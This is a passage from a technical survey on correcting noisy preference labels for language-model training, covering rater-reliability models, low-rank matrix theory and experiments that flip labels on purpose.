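Dawid and Skene's approach assumes that each item has one right answer, but two responses can be nearly equal in quality. Suppose that careful raters would pick the better response 85% of the time on every pair, each deciding independently. All the products are then multiplied by 0.7² = 0.49, and the formula puts rater 1's error rate at 22% instead of 10%. The ranking of the raters doesn't change, but the formula treats disagreement over close pairs as rater error.

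Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, model the closeness of each pair as well. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each item a Bradley-Terry score and each rater k an error rate:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = (1 − ε_k)σ(r_A − r_B) + ε_k σ(r_B − r_A).

This is the prediction inside ℓ_flip with a separate flip rate for each rater. The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting the scores with the flip rates fixed and adjusting the flip rates with the scores fixed. A rater with a flip rate of one half has no influence on the scores, and labels from a rater above one half count as evidence for the opposite preference.

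Crowd-BT doesn't need several labels on the same pair, as long as each item appears in many pairs. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels from 100 raters on 100 items. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly, against 84.9% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. With ten labels on each of 400 pairs, the figures were 89.3% and 80.3%. Spreading the labels over more pairs improved the ranking and did not worsen the estimates of rater reliability. But with one label per pair, each item appeared in 80 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only a few, so its score has to come from another source.

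The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 online workers which of two texts was harder to read, and checked the resulting rankings of 491 documents against known grade levels. Crowd-BT reached 69.8%, the plain Bradley-Terry model 68.2%, and Bradley-Terry after a majority vote on each pair 67.0%. The workers were already fairly good at this task, which left little to correct.

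### Reliable about the wrong thing

Suppose the three raters above ignore quality and choose the longer response, with the same error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in identifying which one is longer. "The longer response" replaces the right answer in the calculation and cancels in the same way. The products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the formula gives the same error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the longer response is the better one in 60% of pairs, the raters' true error rates on quality are 42%, 44% and 46%.

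Adding a rater who judges quality perfectly doesn't help. This rater's products with the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08, which fit a rank-one table exactly if the fourth rater's reliability is 0.2. The only good rater therefore has an estimated error rate of 40% and gets the least weight in the weighted vote.

Two such raters make the problem visible, because they always agree with each other, while the rank-one table predicts an average product of only 0.04. Parisi and colleagues call a group of raters who aim at a different target from everyone else a "cartel", and prove that it raises the rank of the table to two. Their weighted vote can withstand a small cartel. But we can't tell from the labels which group is the cartel, and in preference data the people who favor length could be the majority. If everyone favors length, the table has rank one again and no longer shows the problem.

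The independence assumption therefore concerns the target as well as the raters, and outside information has to fix the target. Pairs with known answers can provide that information, and they also measure error rates efficiently. Scoring rater 1 on 100 such pairs would estimate their error rate with a standard error of 3 points. The agreement formula would need about 700 shared pairs to be as precise. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the average rater was right only a third of the time. Crowd-BT's accuracy was 10.9% when its starting values treated every rater as reliable, and 89.7% when they were based on each rater's results on five pairs with known answers.

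However, the answers must come from somewhere other than the raters. Chen and colleagues suggest that, when no expert is available, a pair can be treated as known if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. If raters share a preference for longer responses, this rule would select the pairs that differ most obviously in length. The known pairs should also include some in which the suspected cue favors the wrong response. On five pairs where the shorter response is right, a rater who picks the longer one 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting most of them right.

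### A language model as the answer key

*RE-PO*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 after earlier versions titled RPO and LCPO, replaces Crowd-BT's table of scores with the language model being trained. Here h is again the model's reward gap in favor of the recorded winner, and each training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, w = (1 − ε)σ(h) / [ (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h) ], using the current error rate of the rater who gave it.
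2. Update the model with the loss wℓ(h) + (1 − w)ℓ(−h), which treats the label as partly right and partly wrong.
3. Move each rater's error rate a tenth of the way toward the average of 1 − w over that rater's labels in the batch.

With ε = 0.1, a label gets w = 0.9 if the model is undecided between the two responses. If the model strongly favors the rejected response (h = −4), w falls to 0.14 and the loss mostly treats the label as reversed. For a given ε, the update is identical to that of ℓ_flip, but here ε changes during training and can differ between raters.

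The paper's proof that the estimated error rates converge to the true ones assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that the flip rate can't be determined from single labels. If the model has instead learned to predict the recorded labels, flips included, the best-fitting flip rate is zero. RE-PO's error rates therefore measure disagreement with the model, and a rater who knows better than the model will appear unreliable. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could lead to high confidence in wrong labels.

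In the main experiments the datasets have no rater identities, so all labels share one error rate. The experiments used four losses on each of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all eight combinations. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%, in a run that started with an estimated error rate of 10%. Starting from 1%, 25% or 45% gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. By the theorem the starting value shouldn't matter, so either the estimates don't converge within one training run or the scores vary a lot between runs.

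The more relevant test uses MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 raters. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The method estimated low error rates for most raters and clearly higher ones for a minority. *RE-PO* doesn't compare these results with those from a single error rate shared by all raters on the same data, so the gain could come entirely from correcting for label noise in general.

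Another experiment treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random flips to copies of the data. The estimated error rates closely followed the true ones, even with two simulated raters of different quality. This supports the method when the errors are random flips. But if the raters and the model shared a habit, w would rise, because the model would predict the habitual choice.

### Differences in scale

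Some variation between raters comes from how they use the scale rather than from mistakes. One person may score most responses between 60 and 80 out of 100, while another uses the full range. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by fitting each rater's score as a slope times a shared reward model's output, plus an offset. A fit based on few scores is erratic, so the method pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the average of all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. With Raj's figures for the PRISM dataset, a rater's own offset gets a weight of about 0.51 after five scores and 0.91 after fifty.

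On 1,394 PRISM raters, this reduced the error in predicting held-out scores by 8.6% compared with one scale for everyone. Fitting each rater separately, without the pull toward the average, reduced it by 7.0%. The method starts to help at five scores per rater and makes predictions worse at around three.

Little of this carries over to preference pairs. Correcting the offsets alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.6 points, and an offset cancels when the same rater compares two responses. A positive slope can't change which response scores higher either, so the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. On MultiPref, where raters choose on a five-point scale, a formula for the method's expected benefit predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj also reports that relabeling PRISM pairs with the corrected rewards and retraining raised held-out accuracy by 12.9 points on a Mistral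 model. But if the correction never changes the order within a rater's pairs, the uncorrected reward model should produce the same new labels, and the gain would be due to the relabeling.

A rater's slope affects how strongly their choices follow the reward gap. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number they call the rater's rationality. A rater with zero rationality chooses at random, and one with negative rationality tends to pick the worse response. Positive rationality plays the same role as 1/ω in the earlier model of uncertain data.

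They predict each rater's rationality from background features, such as age, education and familiarity with language models, rather than estimating it separately for each person. Doubling every rationality and halving every reward would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so they fix the coefficient of one background feature at 1. The procedure then alternates between updating the rewards and updating the remaining coefficients, and their theory gives confidence intervals for both.

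They built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM scores and estimated that raters aged 55 to 64 were 0.283 higher in rationality than the baseline group, with a 95% interval of 0.277 to 0.289. Such narrow intervals are hard to believe, because the theory treats the comparisons as independent although they come from only 1,500 people, and several can come from the same set of scores. A group whose tastes differ from the shared reward would also get a low coefficient, even if its judgment were good. Raj, also using PRISM, found that six demographic features explain almost none of the variation in individual slopes and offsets, so demographics are a doubtful substitute for data on the individual.

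Liu and colleagues use the reward intervals to choose among many candidate answers, picking the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model scored the cautious choices higher, usually by a percent or two. Both methods used the same estimated rewards, so the experiment tests the cautious selection rule, not the rater model. The intervals cover only sampling error, not bias that the raters share.

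### The labels these methods need

| Method | Labels per pair | Labels per rater | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement formula | At least two | Hundreds or thousands shared with each of two other raters | Independent errors |
| Crowd-BT | One | About 20 to 40 in its experiments | Items that recur in many pairs |
| RE-PO | One | No stated minimum | Rater identities; a model that is already mostly right |
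| PEBS | None | At least five numerical scores | Rater identities; a reward model |
| Rationality model | One | No stated minimum | Background information on raters |

RE-PO doesn't state a minimum amount of data per rater, which is a little misleading. Each batch a rater appears in moves the estimate of their error rate only a tenth of the way toward that batch's value. After five batches, the starting value still makes up 59% of the estimate, and its share doesn't fall below 10% until the 22nd.

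Public datasets seldom meet the requirements in the first row. The two UltraFeedback-based datasets in RE-PO's main experiments don't identify raters, and HelpSteer2 has human raters but doesn't release their identities. PRISM identifies its raters, but they score responses within their own conversations, so they have few pairs in common. Of the datasets Raj uses, PluriHarms has the most overlap, with 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts by 100 people, or 100 per prompt. These are ratings of harm, though, not comparisons of two responses.

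Cost is one likely reason. A second label on an old pair costs as much as a first label on a new one, and in Chen and colleagues' simulation, labeling the new pair was the better use of the money. A cheaper compromise would be to label most pairs once and have every rater also label the same small set of pairs with independently established answers.

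## Theory: what a low-rank approximation can and cannot separate

The difference matrix can be built without rater identities or repeated labels. Low-rank methods treat the few directions with the largest singular values as signal and the rest as noise, and statisticians have worked out when this recovers a low-rank matrix from noisy data. In their theorems, though, "signal" means whatever is large and low-rank, which may not be the intended signal.

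### How far noise can turn a direction

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, apply this theory to preference pairs. Their method, ProFS, finds the directions in which toxic texts differ most from harmless ones and removes them from a language model's weights. They assume that the model's representation of a text is a sum of a component common to all text, a context component and noise, and that toxic texts also contain some mixture of k toxic directions. The two texts in a pair share their context, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. After projecting out the common component as well, the difference matrix is

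X = FBᵀ + G.

The columns of B are the toxic directions, each row of F lists how much of them one pair contains, and G is noise. Without noise, the top k directions v from the SVD of X would span exactly the toxic directions. Noise tilts them, but only so far:

sin θ ≤ C‖G‖ / σ_k.

Here θ is the largest angle between the true k-dimensional space and the recovered one, ‖G‖ is the largest singular value of the noise, σ_k is the smallest of the signal's k singular values, and C is a constant that depends on k.

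Context cancels well only if the two texts are closely matched. For the toxicity data, another model wrote a toxic counterpart to each harmless text. Two ordinary responses to a prompt also differ in length, formatting and content, and these differences stay in X. If they are large and regular, they belong to the low-rank part.

The bound comes from theorems by Davis and Kahan (1970) and Wedin (1972). Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply. Let Σ be the true table of variances and covariances, and Σ̂ an estimate of it. The angle between a direction of Σ and the matching direction of Σ̂ then satisfies

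sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap,

where the gap is the difference between that direction's variance and the nearest other one. If the two largest variances are 9 and 1 and the estimation error is 0.4, the first direction is off by at most 6 degrees. If they are 1.1 and 1, the same error gives a bound of 8, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. The plane that contains both directions may still be accurate. For the top d directions taken together, only the gap between the d-th variance and the next one matters, as in the form of the theorem that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses.

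The theorem's bound is fairly tight in the worst case. Yu and colleagues give an example with variances of 3 and 1, in which an error barely larger than 1 makes the estimated first direction perpendicular to the true one. They also extend the bound to rectangular tables such as X, but their statement sets the squared singular value after the last nonzero one to minus infinity, when it should be zero. This mistake would imply zero error whenever we want all k signal directions, which is the case of interest here. With the correct value, the bound is about 4‖G‖/σ₁ when there is a single signal direction and little noise.

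More pairs help if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Such noise adds the same amount to every variance, so it doesn't change which direction has the largest variance, and the estimate converges to the right one. But if some unwanted difference varies more than the signal does, extra pairs only make the estimate of the unwanted direction more precise. The bound for X doesn't show the convergence with equal noise. By Uppaal and colleagues' scaling argument for one toxic direction, the bound shrinks like 1/√N + 1/√D for N pairs and D columns, so it doesn't approach zero if only N grows.

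### How many directions to keep

The traditional way to choose the rank is a scree plot, which Cattell introduced in 1966. The analyst plots the singular values in decreasing order, looks for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, and keeps the values before it.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, explain where the elbow comes from and why it is not the best place to cut. In a large n-by-n table whose entries contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise alone produces singular values that fill the range from 0 to 2, measured in units of √n·σ. A signal with singular value x above 1 appears outside that range, at about x + 1/x. The elbow is at 2, the edge of the range, but cutting at 4/√3, or about 2.31, gives the smallest squared error.

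One of Gavish and Donoho's examples has signal singular values of 1.7 and 2.5, which noise raises to about 2.29 and 2.90. The optimal threshold discards the weaker component even though it is visible above the noise. Its recovered directions are about 36 degrees off, so keeping it gives a squared error of 3.04 for that component, compared with 2.89 if it is dropped. Thresholding can therefore give a lower error than truncating at the true rank. If the noise level σ is unknown, they set the threshold at 2.858 times the median observed singular value.

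Those constants apply when the noise in different entries is unrelated. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) allows correlated noise. The user supplies a generous upper limit on the rank. The algorithm removes that many of the largest singular values, replaces them with values extrapolated from the smaller ones, and computes the best threshold from the resulting estimate of the noise. In a simulation with a 500-by-500 table and signals of strength 4, 3, 2 and 1, keeping three directions was best, and ScreeNOT did so.

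ScreeNOT assumes that none of the noise's singular values stands apart from the rest, so it would keep a large, consistent difference in length as signal. It also minimizes the error in reconstructing the table, which does not necessarily find toxicity or quality. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use ScreeNOT only to narrow the search for a rank. On 50 pairs it mostly gave a rank of 2 or 3, and after cross-validation they chose 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for their larger models.

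If a signal is too weak, no threshold can separate it from the noise. Donoho and colleagues describe a critical strength below which the signal produces no singular value outside the noise block and, in large tables, the recovered directions become unrelated to the true one. For N pairs, D columns and independent noise, the signal's standard deviation along its direction must exceed σ(D/N)^(1/4). With 550,000 pairs and 4,000 columns, the minimum is 0.29σ. Halving that minimum would take 16 times as many pairs because of the fourth root.

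### Why flipped labels do not change the SVD

Reversing two labels in the earlier twelve-number table left its directions and singular values unchanged. The same is true of any table X, because both depend only on XᵀX, which is the sum of the outer products of the rows:

XᵀX = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + d_N d_Nᵀ.

Flipping a label replaces d with −d. Since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, the sum of ddᵀ over all pairs stays the same. The SVD therefore finds the same directions with the same singular values however many labels are flipped. Uppaal and colleagues give this proof to explain why ProFS is robust to flipped labels.

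Label errors don't affect the SVD because it doesn't use the labels. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) makes this explicit in its setup of the same problem. Each row is one option minus the other in a fixed order, and the label is a separate variable used only to fit the reward. Its version of XᵀX therefore describes only how the responses differ, and could be computed before any rater had seen the pairs.

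The invariance is only approximate for ProFS itself. The proof treats the common component as fixed, but the method estimates it by averaging the texts labeled harmless, and flipped labels put some toxic texts into that average. The effect should be small, because Uppaal and colleagues find that the toxic and harmless averages point in almost the same direction.

An SVD does not determine which end of each direction is better, but very few labels can be enough to do so. If the direction is quality, quality decides every choice, and 20% of labels are flipped, a majority vote over 25 labels picks the right end more than 99.9% of the time. So if the intended signal is already one of the top few directions, very little remains to be determined from noisy labels.

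If the intended signal is weak, it may be impossible to find without the labels. Suppose quality always favors the chosen response by 0.2σ in the table with 550,000 pairs and 4,000 columns. This is below the minimum of 0.29σ, so the SVD cannot find it. Averaging all the difference vectors can, because the noise largely cancels and the quality difference remains. The average would be about 23 degrees from the true direction with clean labels and 35 degrees with 20% of them flipped.

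Training on preference pairs begins with a similar average. At the start, the Bradley-Terry loss weights every pair equally, so for a reward that is linear in fixed features, the first step points along the mean difference vector. Uppaal and colleagues derive a related average for the first step of DPO in a simplified model, and describe ProFS as a denoised version of that step. That description is fair if the largest differences between the texts are the ones that should be removed. ProFS is robust to label noise because it relies on this assumption instead of on the labels.

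### Quality and format

A two-column table shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 1 in quality and by 3 in format. Raters always choose the one with higher quality, and format is unrelated to quality. Half the difference vectors are then (1, 3) and half are (1, −3).

The average square is 1 for quality and 9 for format, and the average product of the two is zero. The first SVD direction is therefore format, which accounts for 90% of the total and carries no information about which response won.

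The mean difference vector is (1, 0), which points exactly along the quality axis. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, so 20% flips shrink it to (0.6, 0) and 50% flips reduce it to zero. Below 50%, its direction stays the same, but a shorter vector is harder to distinguish from chance in a small dataset.

Standard PCA subtracts this mean first, so the rows become (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the quality column is all zeros. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the quality column still has a variance of 0.64 after the subtraction, and at 50% it has the full variance of 1. PCA with centering therefore retains the most variance in the quality column when the labels carry no information about quality. An SVD without centering avoids this problem, but its first direction is still format.

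The mean can also be misleading. Suppose quality still decides every choice, but the better response also has more formatting in 70% of pairs. The mean format difference is then 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.2, and the mean difference vector is (1, 1.2). If we use these numbers as weights, a better response with less formatting scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 relative to the worse one. The score therefore ranks all such pairs incorrectly, and they make up 30% of the data.

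Regression can correct for this overlap. Least squares finds the weights w that bring w·d as close as possible to 1 across all pairs. These weights are the mean difference vector multiplied by the inverse of the matrix of average squares and products. The next table compares the methods, with quality first and format second in each bracket.

| Situation | First SVD direction | Mean difference | Least squares |
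|---|---|---|---|
| Quality decides every choice | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The same, with 20% random flips | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Quality decides, but the better response has more formatting in 70% of pairs | (0.15, 0.99) | (1, 1.2) | (1, 0) |
| Format decides 60% of choices, quality the other 40% | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1.8) | (0.4, 0.2) |

In the third row, format is correlated with quality but doesn't influence the raters, and least squares gives it no weight. In the last row, format does influence them. It then contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the least-squares score, more than the 0.4 from quality, so the score follows format whenever the two conflict. This happens once format decides more than half of the choices. With the mean difference vector, it happens once format decides more than 10% of them.

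Least squares works in the third row because quality is a column in the table. If the only columns were format and length, format would get a positive weight as a stand-in for the missing quality column.

Outside information about the unwanted differences could help the SVD separate them from quality. Donoho and colleagues point out that if the covariance of the noise is known, it is better to rescale the table first so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. For preference data, one could estimate that covariance from pairs that experts consider equal in quality. Suppose that among those pairs format has a variance of 9, and quality has a variance of 0.04 because of measurement error. Dividing each column by its standard deviation among the equal pairs reduces format's variance in the main dataset to 1 and raises quality's to 26, so quality becomes the first direction.

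Yao and colleagues instead assume that the reward depends on only k of the d features. With n pairs, the best achievable error then falls from about d/n to about k log(d/k)/n. For 4,000 features, 20 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, that is a drop from 0.4 to 0.01, ignoring constants. The relevant features don't have to vary more than the others, because the fit uses the labels to choose them. But accuracy may be spread over thousands of a language model's internal features, and then the assumption fails. Sparsity also doesn't remove a preference for formatting, if raters have one, because formatting is then one of the relevant features.

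### Tables with a few badly wrong entries

Ordinary PCA is sensitive to large errors, and a single wildly wrong entry can turn its first direction arbitrarily far. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, propose splitting a table M into a low-rank part L and a table of errors S that is mostly zeros. Their method minimizes

(sum of the singular values of L) + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of S), subject to L + S = M.

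The first term favors low rank, and the second favors few errors. For an n-by-n table, the weight λ is set to 1/√n and needs no tuning. With this choice, the method provably recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, even if a fixed fraction of the entries are wrong by any amount.

The proof requires L to have a fairly low rank and to be spread over many rows and columns. A table with a single nonzero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so no method could tell which part it belongs to. The errors must also fall in random places, because errors that fill one column form a low-rank table. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to tables that also have a little noise in every entry, with a recovery error proportional to the size of that noise.

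Robust PCA can't find flipped labels in the difference matrix. A flip reverses the sign of every entry in a row, which changes neither the rank of the matrix nor how widely it is spread. If the clean matrix meets the conditions for the low-rank part L, so does the flipped one. The method would therefore return the flipped matrix as L and identify no errors.

The rater matrix looks more promising, and Candès and colleagues mention movie ratings, some of them tampered with, as a possible application. But its entries are rewards we can't observe, so we have to use a table of labels instead. Each row is a rater, each column is a pair, and each entry is +1 if the rater chose the first response or −1 if they chose the second. In the best case, every pair has one right answer, every rater labels every pair, and each label has the same small chance of being flipped. The right answers then form a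 table of rank one, and the flips are sparse and random, so robust PCA should remove them, but a majority vote on each pair would too.

Real label tables are mostly empty. Candès and colleagues prove a version of their result for tables with 10% of the entries observed, again at random. They chose 10% for illustration and expect a much smaller fraction to be enough when the rank is very low. For the 227 raters in MultiPref, 10% would be about 23 labels per pair.

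One label per pair is too few for any method that relies only on low rank. If each column is filled with copies of its one recorded label, the resulting matrix has rank one and fits the data perfectly, including any flipped labels, so the method cannot identify errors. With two labels per pair, a disagreement shows that there is an error but not which label is wrong. Methods that work with so few labels have to use information from other pairs, for example through the text of the responses.

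Yes-or-no labels are a problem even when the table has no missing entries. If labels are coded as +1 or −1 and raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the average label is 0.2, and every label differs from it by 0.8 or 1.2. These deviations are neither rare, as robust PCA requires, nor small enough for Zhou and colleagues' guarantee to be useful.

Turning rewards into choices can also destroy the low rank. Suppose ten raters have increasing tolerance for length, and the longer responses in ten pairs are too long by increasing amounts. Each rater chooses the longer response if their tolerance exceeds its excess length. The table of tolerance minus excess has rank 2. The table of choices is a staircase of +1s and −1s, and it has rank 10, because neighboring rows differ in exactly one column and those differences are independent. Robust PCA could misclassify some of these consistent choices as errors.

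Habits that raters share violate the requirement that errors be placed at random. If most raters favor length, their errors concentrate in the columns where the longer response is worse. Those columns look like agreement, so the errors end up in L.

### Tables that compare responses with one another

Another table has a row and a column for each response, and each entry is the probability P that the row's response beats the column's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), are the reward of the row's response minus that of the column's, so the table of log-odds has rank 2 however many responses there are. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons ...?*, study a wider class of tables that have low rank after a transformation such as log-odds. They use matrix completion, which fills in missing entries by assuming low rank, to rank all the items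 from a small share of the possible pairs. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) summarizes their result as requiring about rN log N comparisons for N items and rank r. With 1,000 items and rank 2, that is roughly 14,000 comparisons, up to a constant, out of half a million possible pairs.

Random flips disturb this structure because they shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. For four responses whose rewards are spaced 2.20 apart, a 20% flip rate raises the rank from 2 to 4. The flips change every off-diagonal entry, so robust PCA is the wrong tool. It is designed for data in which only a few entries are wrong, such as when someone has tampered with a few of the comparisons.

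Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, address that problem for language models. They estimate each probability from repeated comparisons, convert it to log-odds, fill in missing entries, and apply robust PCA. To test the method, they had GPT-4 Turbo rank 15 responses to one prompt, which asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. They built a Bradley-Terry table from the ranking, then deleted 10% of the comparisons and corrupted another 10% at random. The method restored the original table and the correct ranking.

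The test favors the method because the table follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly before the corruption. The theorem does not cover this test. For Bradley-Terry tables, it allows at most one corrupted entry in a row for every 1,024 responses, so with 15 responses it allows none. With 15 responses, it also requires more than a hundred billion independent comparisons of each pair. The experiment shows that the method can work well outside these conditions, at least on ideal data.

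Ordinary preference data contain almost no information that such a method can use. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own small table. If a pair is compared only once, its estimated probability is 0 or 1 and its log-odds are infinite. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their log-odds, so any table with two or three responses has rank 2 or less. Limiting the rank to 2 therefore excludes nothing unless the table has at least four responses. *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (2017) gives each item a vector of features, which allows comparisons of some items to inform the ranking of others. A reward model does the same for responses to different prompts, and it is trained on the labels as they were recorded.

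## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

To test how well a method copes with random flips, researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, train on the result, and compare the outcome with training on the original labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample a fixed share of the pairs uniformly at random and swap the chosen and rejected responses in each. The experimenter then knows exactly which labels were reversed.

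Studies measure the damage from flipped labels in two main ways. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the recorded winner the higher reward. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's response to a comparison response. The comparison response may come from the model before preference training, from the dataset, or from a model trained with plain DPO, so win rates from different papers may not be comparable.

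A noise rate can differ from a flip rate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), 50% noise lowers a reward model's average on the RewardBench benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.757. But 50% noise there means that half of the labels are arbitrary, and some arbitrary labels are right by chance. With only two possible labels, this would amount to a flip rate of 25%, while a flip rate of 50% would leave no information in the labels.

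### How much damage random flips do

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, started from error-free labels by training an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter language model and to judge the results after DPO training. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering helpfully in dialogues from Anthropic's HH dataset.

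Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowers the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowers it by 20 to 30 points. Liang and colleagues cite the 30-point figure without mentioning that it applies only near the top of the noise range. The theory predicts this steeper drop, since the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows about 6-fold at a flip rate of 30%, 25-fold at 40% and 100-fold at 45%. Even at 45%, the trained model won slightly more than half of the comparisons.

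Gao and colleagues also tried noise that falls mostly on close pairs, and noise from an imperfect reward model. At equal rates, all three kinds did similar damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't help, and more dropout made things worse. Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped against some kinds of noise, but Liang and colleagues report that it didn't help against random flips.

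In the same year, Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on the HH data with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Their preference accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
| Robust DPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 |

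Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy in every column, but its accuracy falls by 7.4 points as the share of flipped labels rises from 0% to 40%, nearly as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead over DPO is already present with no labels flipped. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels already contain noise. That may be right, but the results would look the same if Dr. DPO's loss function were better suited to this dataset and training schedule.

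When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.36% to 49.00%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.67% to 61.65%. The rise is harder to explain, since flipping labels can hardly have made them more informative. It is probably due to chance, or to an effect on some trait that GPT-4 rates highly but that has little to do with the labels.

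In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ROPO also led DPO before any labels were flipped, by 22 points with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 35.2%, while ROPO's went from 78.8% to 79.2%. They also removed ROPO's parts one at a time on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled responses. With Mistral-7B and 40% of labels flipped, the noise-tolerant loss alone accounted for 3.7 of ROPO's 5.0-point gain over DPO. Filtering added 1.7 points, and the newly written responses subtracted 0.4.

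DPO also appears to memorize flipped labels. With Mistral-7B on TL;DR and 20% of labels flipped, DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. ROPO improved from 68.8% to 77.8% over the same passes. With unlimited data, random flips would not change any ranking, so much of the harm in these experiments must come from limited data and from training long enough to fit individual errors.

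### Rankings last longer than reward gaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, on 160,800 HH pairs with flip rates from 0% to 50%. At 10% flips, preference accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

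Wu treats the reward gap as the signal and says accuracy is insensitive to its loss. But a reward model that fits flipped data correctly should show smaller gaps. Under the flip formula, a gap of 3 halves at a flip rate of 15%, and very small gaps halve at 25%. DeBERTa falls within that range, while Gemma's gap shrinks less than expected. The shrinkage still matters if a developer uses the rewards to train a language model with a fixed penalty β, because smaller rewards make the penalty relatively stronger.

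More worryingly, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips don't favor long responses, so they can't have taught the models this preference. Perhaps the models relied more on length, a simple cue, as the evidence for subtler qualities weakened. If so, random errors can strengthen a model's preference for a spurious feature even when the errors are unrelated to that feature.

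Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the pick with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking this way shrank as more labels were flipped and vanished at 50%. Wu finds it alarming that the highest score still rose with the number of candidates, even for the model trained with 50% of labels flipped. That would happen with any scoring rule, including a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 8.

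Finally, Wu flipped 30% of the labels selectively. The study counted how often each resulting DeBERTa model ranked a test pair differently from the model trained on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest reward gaps | 23% |
| The 30% with the smallest reward gaps | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Wu's result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that noise concentrated on close pairs was no worse than random noise. The results probably differ because the two experiments corrupted the labels to different degrees. In Gao's simulation, the better response in a close pair still won at least half the time. Wu reversed every close pair, so the labels on those pairs were consistently wrong. Real near-ties look more like Gao's simulation, unless the raters share a habit that decides them.

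### Whether the methods rank the same way everywhere

Three studies from 2026 compared correction methods on flipped data. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge to test UDPO, which is the loss ℓ_flip under a new name. For each comparison, they tuned every competing method, including IPO, a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed reward gap instead of an ever larger one.

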